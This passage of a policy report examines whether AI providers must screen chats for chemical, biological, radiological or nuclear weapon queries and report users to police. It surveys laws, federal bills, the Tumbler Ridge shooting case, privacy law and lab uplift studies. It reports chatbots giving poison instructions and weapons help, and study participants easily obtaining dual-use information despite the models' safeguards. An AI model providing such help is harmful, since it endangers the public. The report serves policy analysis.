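An older British law comes closer to requiring reports about users. Under section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, a person who has information that they know or believe might materially help to prevent an act of terrorism must tell the police as soon as reasonably practicable. Failing to do so without a reasonable excuse is an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. A safety reviewer who believed that a user was planning a biological attack for a political cause could face this duty. A classifier's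 flag would probably not create the duty until someone had read it, so the section gives companies no reason to monitor their users.

Canada has no AI statute either. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. It has only a voluntary code from 2023 for companies that develop or run advanced generative AI. Canadian politicians have since demanded that companies report dangerous users to the police.

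### One refused user under each law

The user from the beginning of this report spends three weeks asking a chatbot about obtaining and growing a dangerous virus. Suppose the classifier blocks every dangerous question, a reviewer decides the user probably wants a weapon, the provider bans the account, and nobody is hurt.

In California, the provider has nothing to report, because no catastrophic risk has caused harm, nobody has stolen the model and the model has deceived no one. The same will be true in New York and Illinois once their laws take effect. The reviewer's conclusion about the user does not affect the duty to report under any of the three laws.

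The EU AI Act doesn't require a report either, because its reporting duty covers only serious incidents, which must have led to actual harm or a breach of certain rights. The EU's Digital Services Act might require one. It requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is likely to happen. But a hosting service is one that stores information for its users, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot qualifies. The same law also forbids imposing a general obligation on hosting services to monitor what they store.

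In China, the provider would probably have to report the user, though this depends on whether asking the questions was itself illegal activity. In Britain, the reviewer might have to report under the Terrorism Act, but only if the suspected attack met the legal definition of terrorism, which a plan to poison a relative would not. In Canada, no AI law requires a report.

Suppose the classifier misses several questions and the user receives detailed help, then loses interest. This is a much more serious failure by the provider, but the three American laws and the EU AI Act still require no report. If the user poisons three people and one dies, and the incident falls under EU law, the developer must report it to the EU once it learns that its model contributed. It is unclear whether the American state laws would also require a report. If 60 people die after the model gave expert-level help that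 was not publicly available, all four laws apply.

Outside China, the clearest reporting duties begin only after an attack has happened. Companies can report users earlier where privacy law allows it.

### What companies have promised

Companies do most of today's screening under their own policies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining which levels of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below them. OpenAI, for example, defines a "High" level of biological and chemical capability in its Preparedness Framework and promises safeguards before it releases a model that reaches that level.

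Such frameworks, which also cover refusal training and classifiers, govern far more of a provider's daily work than the statutes do, but companies can revise them. The state laws partly change this by requiring large developers to follow whatever framework they have published. They also discourage specific commitments, because a company risks a penalty if it misses a detection rate it promised but risks very little by promising to "take appropriate measures". A regulator that wanted precise promises would probably have to set minimum contents for the frameworks.

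The White House accord is another voluntary commitment. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, and a company could adopt all three measures without ever reporting a user.

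### Three federal proposals

Congress had passed none of the three main proposals for federal duties by early October 2026. The House had only one working week left in mid-September before a break until after the November elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House on 25 June. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers it covers. Those developers would have seven days to report certain events and capabilities to the Secretary, or less if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The Commerce Department would have 48 hours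 to pass the most serious reports on to congressional leaders, as the sponsor's announcement on Capitol Releases confirms. The maximum penalty would be $2 million for each day of a violation.

Unlike the state laws, the bill would require developers to report a dangerous capability before anyone had used it. A developer would have to report that its model could give people without the necessary skills serious help with a CBRN weapon. It could learn this from laboratory tests, without examining users' conversations.

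The bill also covers near misses, so it could apply to some individual users' cases. A developer would have to report when serious harm was reasonably likely and failed to happen only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as the user's lack of ability or intent. A request blocked by a classifier would not qualify, but a case in which the user received detailed help and then lost interest might, if serious harm had been reasonably likely. A developer that banned a user after the model had already answered could argue that it had nothing to report, because the ban was the safeguard that prevented the harm.

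A near-miss report could also identify a person, because each report would have to include any known or suspected "threat actor". The Secretary could share the report with police and intelligence agencies. The bill would therefore produce some reports about users without imposing a general duty to make them. The Secretary could add other kinds of incident by regulation, but only if they relate to serious harm to national security or public safety.

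The bill would bar agencies from using a developer's report to regulate or penalise that developer, except to enforce the reporting duty itself or to respond to a danger. This should make developers more willing to admit that a classifier failed, but the bill does not require them to run one.

#### The Frontier Act

The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a broader bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, with four other sponsors. It was still before House committees on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require developers to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours, and to tell the police within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The penalty could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

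The bill's definition of an incident resembles California's, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, points out that three of its four triggers require no harm. For example, theft of a model's parameters would count even if nobody was injured. The fourth trigger, which covers a person who uses a model to make a weapon, requires harm from a catastrophic risk. This bill therefore also would not require providers to report a user whose request was refused.

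It could still lead to compulsory screening. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent, government-licensed organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether their monitoring and safeguards were adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An assessor could conclude that a model with strong biological abilities fails this test unless it has a classifier. The Illinois audit is narrower if it only checks whether a company keeps its own promises, because a company that promised too little could still pass.

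The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. That power applies to the company, so it would be poorly suited to dealing with one dangerous account.

#### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third proposal in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters' reporting on the terms. Developers would have to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in court. The senators had published no text by 14 September, so these terms come from unnamed aides and others close to the talks.

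A duty of care like this could make screening compulsory in practice. Every leading developer already runs classifiers for biological weapons, so a developer that ran none would struggle to argue that it had designed its product with enough care. Regulators and courts would later decide how good the classifiers must be. The reported terms do not mention telling an authority about a user.

The draft would also override state AI laws, but the extent is not public. If it replaced the California, New York and Illinois laws without adding its own incident-reporting requirement, companies could have a stronger duty to prevent a CBRN attack but no AI-specific duty to report one.

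## Reporting users to the authorities and to other companies

Outside China, AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to tell the police about a user. OpenAI has been criticized over two cases in which it banned people without telling the authorities. In one, users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. In the other, a teenager had discussed gun violence and later carried out a school shooting in Canada. The shooting did not involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but OpenAI has disclosed far more about how it handled the teenager's account than about the first case.

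### Two bans without a report

Most of what the public knows about the weapons questions comes from unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal's July 2026 investigation, summarised in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Pearl reports that OpenAI said most of the questions concerned poisons. OpenAI also said it refers such conversations to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible.

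One user received detailed instructions for making a lethal poison and said something about killing their parents, according to Mediafax's *ChatGPT a oferit instrucțiuni despre crearea armelor biologice*, a Romanian summary of the investigation. Nobody has published the conversation, so the remark might have been a joke or part of a story. Still, asking for a poison and mentioning possible victims seems enough to justify at least calling the police.

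In the Canadian case, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, six of them at the local secondary school. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed that the company's software had detected the attacker's account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). After human review, OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". When the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching repeat offenders had missed.

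The ban therefore did not end the attacker's use of ChatGPT. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on the chat history, describes repeated conversations about firearms between June 2025 and the attack. The attacker also discussed explosives and fantasies about mass shootings.

Less is certain about the decision not to call the police. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, and that OpenAI's leaders overruled some who wanted to report it. In the lawsuit it filed on 21 September 2026, British Columbia alleges that the reviewers had concluded that the user posed a credible risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Lawyers for the victims' families allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case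 would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*.

No court has tested these claims. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts 38 lawsuits over the shooting in the same California court and notes that OpenAI has not yet answered the substance of any of them. OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia. The article also reports the province's claim that one call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack. This is possible, but nobody can know what the police would have found or done eight months before the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

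OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a date for the company to consider the risk imminent. O'Leary writes that the company would report the same account today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current procedure. After a first human review, investigators assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

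The danger still has to be imminent, which suits a shooting better than a biological weapon. Someone who has spent three months learning to grow a virus may be serious and still be a year from success. If OpenAI applied "imminent" literally, it could ban this person without ever reporting them to anyone.

### What American law lets a company disclose

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), a 1986 federal law, limits when a company may read its users' communications or hand them over. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) lists the main exceptions. A company may read messages if it needs to do so to run or protect its service, or if the user has consented, which companies usually try to establish through a privacy policy. It may give messages to the authorities in response to a valid legal order or in an emergency. Congress wrote the ECPA with telephone calls and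 email in mind, and courts have not settled how far it covers conversations with a chatbot.

The emergency exception applies when a company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the authorities need the information without delay. It permits but does not require disclosure. OpenAI (2026) applies a similar test in its policy on government requests for data. A user's threat to poison a water supply tomorrow clearly qualifies for the exception. A virus project that might succeed in a year is less clear, because the company would have to explain why the police could not wait for a court order. Congress could remove this doubt by expressly allowing companies to report people who appear to be seeking a CBRN weapon.

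Police can also request data themselves by invoking an emergency. OpenAI received 10 such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It may have been unable to find accounts for some of the others, so the single disclosure does not prove that it applies the test strictly. It received 28 requests in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

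Privacy rules probably did not prevent OpenAI from reporting the Tumbler Ridge account. Tom's Hardware points out that the privacy policy for users outside the United States and the European Union already allowed the company to share personal data with governments to protect the public.

#### Why compulsory searches are riskier than compulsory reports

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government. It ordinarily does not apply when a company searches its own servers for its own reasons and tells the police what it found, a rule lawyers call the private search doctrine. But if the government sufficiently encourages or takes part in the search, a court can treat the company as acting for the government. The search might then have required a warrant, and the court could exclude the evidence from trial.

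Congress avoided this problem with child sexual abuse material. It requires online services to report the material they discover, but expressly does not require them to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a defendant argued that Yahoo and Facebook had searched his accounts on the government's behalf. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument because the companies had been free not to search, writing that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". According to de Mello Barreto, other federal appeals courts have also rejected challenges to the reporting law.

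If Congress ordered AI companies to run classifiers on every conversation, this defence would no longer be available. A court might still accept the searches for another reason, such as an exceptional need to protect the public, but prosecutors would have to win that argument. A screening duty could therefore help companies block more attempts but make it harder to convict the people responsible.

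Whether a company employee reads a conversation before reporting it can also affect whether the police need a warrant to open it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a user's files to known abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. The Ninth Circuit held that the police needed a warrant to look at the files. Other appeals courts have allowed the police to open such files without one, partly because a match with a known image is almost certain to be correct. A weapons classifier is much less certain, so its flag would be weaker grounds for opening a conversation that no employee had read. Having a reviewer read the flagged text before the company reports it catches mistakes and reduces the risk that a court will exclude the evidence. Under Anthropic's arrangement for business customers, in which automated systems search the logs, that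 reviewer would have to work for the customer.

### Two reporting systems that already exist

American companies already report their customers to the authorities on a large scale. Online services report child sexual abuse material, and banks file suspicious activity reports about possible crimes such as money laundering. The figures below come from the bodies that receive the reports, a 2024 Stanford University study, and a survey of 19 banks published in 2018 by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group.

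| | Child abuse material | Suspicious bank activity |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Company knows of apparent abuse material | Bank knows or has reason to suspect that a transaction, usually of at least $5,000, is linked to crime |
| Duty to look | No | Yes |
| Recipient | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police | Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury |
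| Deadline | As soon as reasonably possible | 30 days, or 60 if the bank has no suspect; an immediate phone call in urgent cases |
| Yearly volume | 20.5 million reports (2024) | About 4.6 million reports (fiscal year 2023) |
| Share found useful | An estimated 5% to 8% lead to an arrest | About 4% lead the police to contact the bank again |
| Cost | No industry total | About $2.4 billion a year at the 19 banks, including related checks |

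The two measures of usefulness are not directly comparable, because an arrest is a much stronger result than a follow-up call, and police can use a bank's report without calling the bank, by searching FinCEN's database. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports from banks in recent investigations. The Bank Policy Institute also represents companies that would like lighter rules.

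Even so, the survey shows that a vague trigger for reporting creates a lot of work. The 19 banks reviewed about 16 million automated alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. If police followed up 4% of those reports, there was one follow-up for every 625 alerts. Dividing the $2.4 billion by the number of reports gives $3,750 each, which overstates the cost of a report because the money also paid for other checks.

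Child abuse reports are easier to produce because possessing the material is itself a crime and software can recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints. OpenAI says that its reports may include the material, along with information about the user and the victim, and that it may file several reports about one user. It made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence in the third quarter.

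Very little of this automation would carry over to weapons queries, because a question about growing a virus is usually legal and no fingerprint identifies a dangerous one. But NCMEC is a useful model for a body that receives reports, since a single specialised organisation could learn to recognise serious cases and would know which police force to call.

Bank reports are a closer comparison because bank staff, like AI providers, have to decide whether ordinary-looking behaviour hides a crime. A reporting duty for AI providers could also repeat a problem with bank reporting. Regulators fine banks for failing to report but seldom object when they report too much. The economist Előd Takáts has argued that large fines lead banks to file so many reports that investigators cannot pick out the important ones, a problem he calls "crying wolf".

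The number of reports need not be a problem if people review the flags first. Reporting all of the hundreds of ChatGPT users in the Wall Street Journal's investigation would add very little to the millions of reports in the table. But sending flags without review would, in the earlier example, add 18 million false reports a year, nearly as many as all the reports NCMEC receives.

#### Whether a chat is like a bank record

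Congress can require banks to watch their customers because the Supreme Court gives bank records little protection. It upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping rules in 1974, and in 1976 it ruled that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they share with a bank. But a federal appeals court extended Fourth Amendment protection to stored email in 2010, and the Supreme Court extended it to mobile phone location history in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018).

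de Mello Barreto applies three factors from *Carpenter* to AI. Courts consider how revealing the data is, how much of life it covers, and whether people can avoid producing it. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal intimate thoughts, and hundreds of millions of people have them. The third factor is weaker, because people choose what to type, whereas a phone records its location automatically. On balance, a duty to monitor chats would be harder to defend in court than a duty to monitor bank accounts. de Mello Barreto thinks a narrow scan for signs of catastrophic misuse, with limits on what the company keeps and sends, would have a better chance than blanket surveillance.

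### Would companies stop looking?

de Mello Barreto warns that companies might search less if they had to report whatever they found. The argument is easiest to assess as a comparison of costs. Suppose a company gains B from searching for dangerous users, in safety and reputation, and that the search costs s. It will search if B is greater than s. If it must also report the n users it finds, at a cost of r each, it will search only if

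B > s + n × r.

The duty therefore discourages only companies for which B lies between s and s + n × r. Counting only staff time, n × r is small. If a company found 300 serious cases a year and each report cost as much as a bank's report does, the total would be about $1.1 million, too little to change OpenAI's behaviour.

Lawsuits could make r much larger. British Columbia's main claim depends on what OpenAI's reviewers knew, and a company that kept no logs would have left the province with much less evidence. Sharma says the province also claims that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If that claim succeeds, companies may make fewer public commitments to detect and refer threats.

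The record on child abuse material supports both sides. In 2023 Facebook made nearly 18 million reports and Apple made 267, under the same law. Their services differ, but much of the gap exists because Apple searched far less. A company can also make itself unable to read users' conversations, as Meta did when it encrypted WhatsApp. de Mello Barreto expects that AI companies could do something similar by running models on users' devices. On the other hand, Facebook made its millions of reports without any duty to search.

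The largest AI developers have strong reasons to keep searching for weapons queries, because they have published safety frameworks that state laws increasingly require them to follow. The worry that providers will stop searching is more convincing for small inference services that advertise privacy and have no framework. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring every provider to publish how many conversations it screens, how many flags its staff review and how many users it reports. A company could still lawfully report zero for all three, so the rule would probably not count as compelling a search. But its customers and regulators would see that it was not searching.

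OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of bans (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

### Designing a duty for weapons queries

A law could require a report for every attempt to get forbidden information, or only for a credible threat. Requiring a report for every attempt is easier to apply, but it also covers students, novelists and people testing the chatbot. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told TechCentral.ie that current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist or a pathogen researcher from someone planning a crime.

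A better trigger would be a trained reviewer's reasonable belief that the user wants to cause serious harm with a CBRN weapon. This would cover the user who asked for a poison and mentioned killing their parents, unless the context showed it was a joke, but not a curious student whose questions a classifier blocked. The danger would not have to be imminent, because a weapons project can take months. The trigger should also apply when the model refused to answer, because the user could ask another chatbot.

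#### Who receives the report

Local police can visit a user's home and may already know the user, but few officers can judge a conversation about virology. The FBI has specialists in weapons of mass destruction in its field offices, so it is the natural recipient of reports in the United States. According to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, Canada's AI minister and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. This should prevent some needless investigations, but another group of people would read private conversations.

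Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that the minister later asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether the RCMP should see it. A new reporting threshold would normally apply only to later cases, so a reporting law should state whether companies must also review earlier ones.

Many users live in a different country from the company. OpenAI has promised Canada that it will set up direct contacts with Canadian police. But an automatic duty to inform the user's own government would be dangerous where that government calls its critics terrorists. The law could instead require companies to report foreign users through an agency such as the FBI, which could refuse to pass on a report that looked political.

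#### What the report contains

A recent case in Brazil shows how the contents of a report can matter. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, and the FBI informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

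If that is true, the investigators lacked important evidence. ChatGPT's replies might show that it and the user were writing a story, or that ChatGPT had suggested the plan. In a weapons case, they would also show whether the user had received usable help. A report should therefore contain both sides of the flagged exchange, enough of the surrounding conversation to understand it, the account details, and the reviewer's reasons. The company should keep the rest of the user's history unless a court orders its release.

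Such a report might contain weapons instructions, so the company would need a secure way to send it. For nuclear cases, the recipient would also need staff with security clearances. De Mello Barreto suggests deleting reported data after a fixed period and allowing the police to use it only to prevent catastrophic harm. Without the limit on police use, investigators could soon use a system created to stop pandemics to pursue minor drug offences.

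#### Deadlines, mistakes and notice

The bank rules combine a slow deadline with a fast one. A similar law for AI could require a phone call within 24 hours if someone may be in immediate danger, and a written report within 30 days otherwise. About eight months passed between the Tumbler Ridge ban and the attack, so even a report sent at the slower deadline would have arrived months before the attack. Providers should also have to preserve the conversations as soon as a reviewer considers a case serious. Otherwise, a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days could send a report just as it deletes the evidence. Since 2024, companies that report child abuse material have had to keep the related data for a year.

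Companies also need protection from lawsuits by people they report in error. Banks have broad immunity for their reports, while online services lose theirs if they act maliciously or recklessly. The narrower immunity seems better for AI, because it leaves an innocent user some remedy against a company that reported them without reading the conversation. The law should also protect a company that carefully reviews a case and decides not to report it, because protecting only reports would encourage companies to report borderline cases.

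A bank is not allowed to tell customers that it has reported them, because they might destroy evidence or flee. Even if an AI company keeps a report secret, banning the account warns its owner that something has happened. Police sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open during an investigation, and they could ask an AI company to do the same for a few days while the company blocked all dangerous answers.

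Never telling people that a company reported them would be unfair to those reported by mistake, because they could not challenge the report. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but someone who wins the appeal may still have a police file. A law could require the authorities to notify the person once an investigation has closed, unless a court approves a delay. Users should also know the general rules in advance. TechCentral.ie describes a proposal under which companies would at least have to state whether they monitor conversations and when they might pass them to the police.

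### The therapist's duty to warn

Courts could create a reporting duty without new legislation. British Columbia bases its first claim on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her about two months later. The California Supreme Court held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

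In that case, someone had told the police and the woman still died. This weakens the province's claim that a phone call could have prevented the shooting, and shows that a report's usefulness depends on how its recipient responds.

Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University notes that no court has applied the *Tarasoff* duty to an AI company. The duty depends on a "special relationship" between therapist and patient, and Bryan Choi, a law professor, told TechCentral.ie that current law recognises no such relationship between a chatbot and its user. Sharma adds that therapists have licences and training in assessing threats, which AI companies lack. She also worries that bias in monitoring software's training data could lead it to flag members of minority groups more often.

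The comparison is fairer to AI companies than these critics suggest. OpenAI already asks mental health experts to help assess difficult cases, and it may have months of a person's conversations, while a therapist has an hour a week. But a reviewer reading a log usually can't ask the person what a remark meant, as a therapist can.

A duty to warn may also discourage people from seeking help. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that mandatory duty-to-warn laws for therapists increased homicides by about 5% in the American states that had them. Dangerous patients may have stopped confiding in their therapists, or therapists may have avoided such patients. This is one study comparing states that differed in other ways, so it is weak evidence about chatbots. TechCentral.ie describes a similar concern that people would stop using chatbots for mental health support if they feared being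 reported to the authorities.

The therapist's duty is too narrow for most CBRN cases. California later limited its main rule on therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. A user who wants to poison their parents has identifiable victims, but someone who plans to release a virus may not, and no company can privately warn an entire city. A statute on weapons could require companies to warn a public authority instead.

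### Telling other AI companies

A banned user can open an account with another company the same day, and that company will know nothing about them. De Mello Barreto considers this the main weakness of purely internal monitoring. The lack of shared information also helps attackers who have not been banned anywhere but split their work among several providers.

AI companies already share some information, as Anthropic did after banning the virologists' platform in May 2026. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information about threats and weaknesses in safeguards. This can help a company improve its classifier, but it does not help the company identify new customers whom a competitor has recently banned.

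To recognise a banned user, companies would have to share identifiers such as email addresses, phone numbers or payment details. They could first convert these into scrambled codes, so that a company learned something only if it had the same customer. But a banned user with a new email address and card would not match, which is another reason verified identities would make sharing more effective.

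In the United States, the ECPA generally lets a company give account records to another private company but restricts disclosure of what people wrote, so the second company may receive a warning without the evidence behind it. In Europe, data protection law tightly restricts how private companies handle information about criminal offences, so a shared list of users would probably need its own legal basis.

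If companies copy each other's bans, one company's mistake could cut someone off from all of them. Suppose each of four companies wrongly bans 0.1% of its innocent users, and the mistakes are independent. Without sharing, an innocent person who uses all four has a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing every account. With copying, the chance would be 1 − 0.999^4, or about 0.4%. A virologist's chance without sharing is much higher than one in a trillion, because the companies' classifiers tend to make similar mistakes. Copying would still increase it, since a single ban would be enough to lose every account.

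Companies should treat a competitor's warning as a reason to review an account, and ban the user only if they find evidence of their own. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act could serve as a model. It lets banks that register with FinCEN share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. A version for AI companies could cover only suspected CBRN misuse, record every exchange for an auditor, and delete warnings that no other company had confirmed within a year.

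Sharing information about a banned user with other companies also has no effect if that user downloads an open-weight model. A report to the police could still help, since they can investigate a person whichever model that person uses.

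## Whether screening and monitoring should be compulsory

The largest AI developers already screen conversations for weapons requests. A legal duty would therefore matter most for providers that do not, and for any developer that later decides screening is not worth the effort. Supporters and opponents of a duty disagree about how much danger there is and about who should judge whether a safeguard is good enough.

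### Five ways to regulate a provider

The least demanding option is to leave screening and monitoring to company discretion, as the White House accord does. A provider complies by keeping its own promises, and its board and an outside assessor check that it does. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, objects that companies still largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. Discretion does allow quick corrections, as when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier within weeks of complaints.

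California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure. A full disclosure duty would require a provider to publish what it screens for, how well its classifiers perform and how many users it bans or reports. Auditors and whistleblowers could then compare the published account with what the company does. But disclosure works best when customers punish bad results, and most of the people an engineered virus would infect are not the provider's customers. A law firm, for example, has little reason to pay more for a research tool with a better virology filter.

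Under a performance standard, a provider could use any method that passed an independent test. Panjabi wants independent evaluators to attack models before release, and the licensed assessors in the proposed FRONTIER Act would do something similar. The test would need both a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false positive rate, because a provider could meet the first by blocking everything and the second by blocking nothing. It would take about 460 harmful prompts to measure a sensitivity of 95% to within two percentage points, and about 3,000 harmless prompts, none of them flagged, to show that the false positive rate is below 0.1%.

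Someone would have to write these prompts, keep them secret and replace them regularly, since a developer that knew them could train its classifier on them. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab might be able to do this. According to the Hindustan Times, it has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Lab would need strong guarantees of independence, because up to two thirds of its money could come from companies it would be examining.

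A law could instead prescribe the method, such as an output classifier, a 90-day log or an identity check. An inspector can verify these quickly, but a provider could comply with a classifier that hardly works. China's 2024 technical document comes closest to prescribing a method for chatbots, as it sets the number of violations that should lead to suspension. None of the three US federal proposals on AI prescribes a classifier.

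Liability leaves the choice of safeguards to the provider and makes it pay if its carelessness contributes to harm. British Columbia and the families of the Tumbler Ridge victims are seeking this in court. Nobody checks the safeguards beforehand, so this approach relies on the threat of a lawsuit, which can motivate a company only up to the amount it can pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If a pandemic caused $5 trillion in damage, a developer that could pay $50 billion would face 1% of the cost, while an inference service with $5 million would face a millionth of it. The victims would also have to prove which model had helped the attacker.

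### What the experiments found about novices

Whether the threat justifies compulsory screening and monitoring depends partly on how much AI helps people who could not otherwise make a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants in both groups received no teaching and used a harmless virus to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

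The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no sign of a benefit, but the trial could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

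Other measures favoured AI. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and the group grew cells successfully about six days earlier. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Active Site, which ran the trial, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect" in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* That claim seems right.

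In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 47 experts in biosecurity or virology and 30 people with strong forecasting records to predict the results. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without. The forecast for the AI group was about five times too high, so expert intuition about uplift is a poor basis for a law.

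Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect for work done at a computer. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better.

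Someone "four times as accurate" can still be wrong most of the time. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about failed experiments, novices with AI averaged 28% and experts 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, so the novices apparently got much less from the models than they could have.

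Both experiments used models from about the same period, so a difference in models probably does not explain why the results differ. Zhang and colleagues measured whether people reached the right answer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether they could get cells and DNA to behave as intended. One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn from a mentor and by failing repeatedly. Students may need more than 50 attempts to learn to transfer liquid accurately.

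Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation for the novices' failure. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND read the conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also found that 2026 models were more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the novices' failure is less reassuring, because better models could remove that obstacle without anyone becoming more skilled. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. But correct advice does not guarantee a successful experiment, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models.

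Neither experiment tested what a screening duty would add. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, and so few people succeeded that classifiers could hardly have made a visible difference. In the computer study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This suggests the safeguards of mid-2025 were weak, but providers have since replaced many of them. A better experiment would include a third group using models with the classifiers a law would require.

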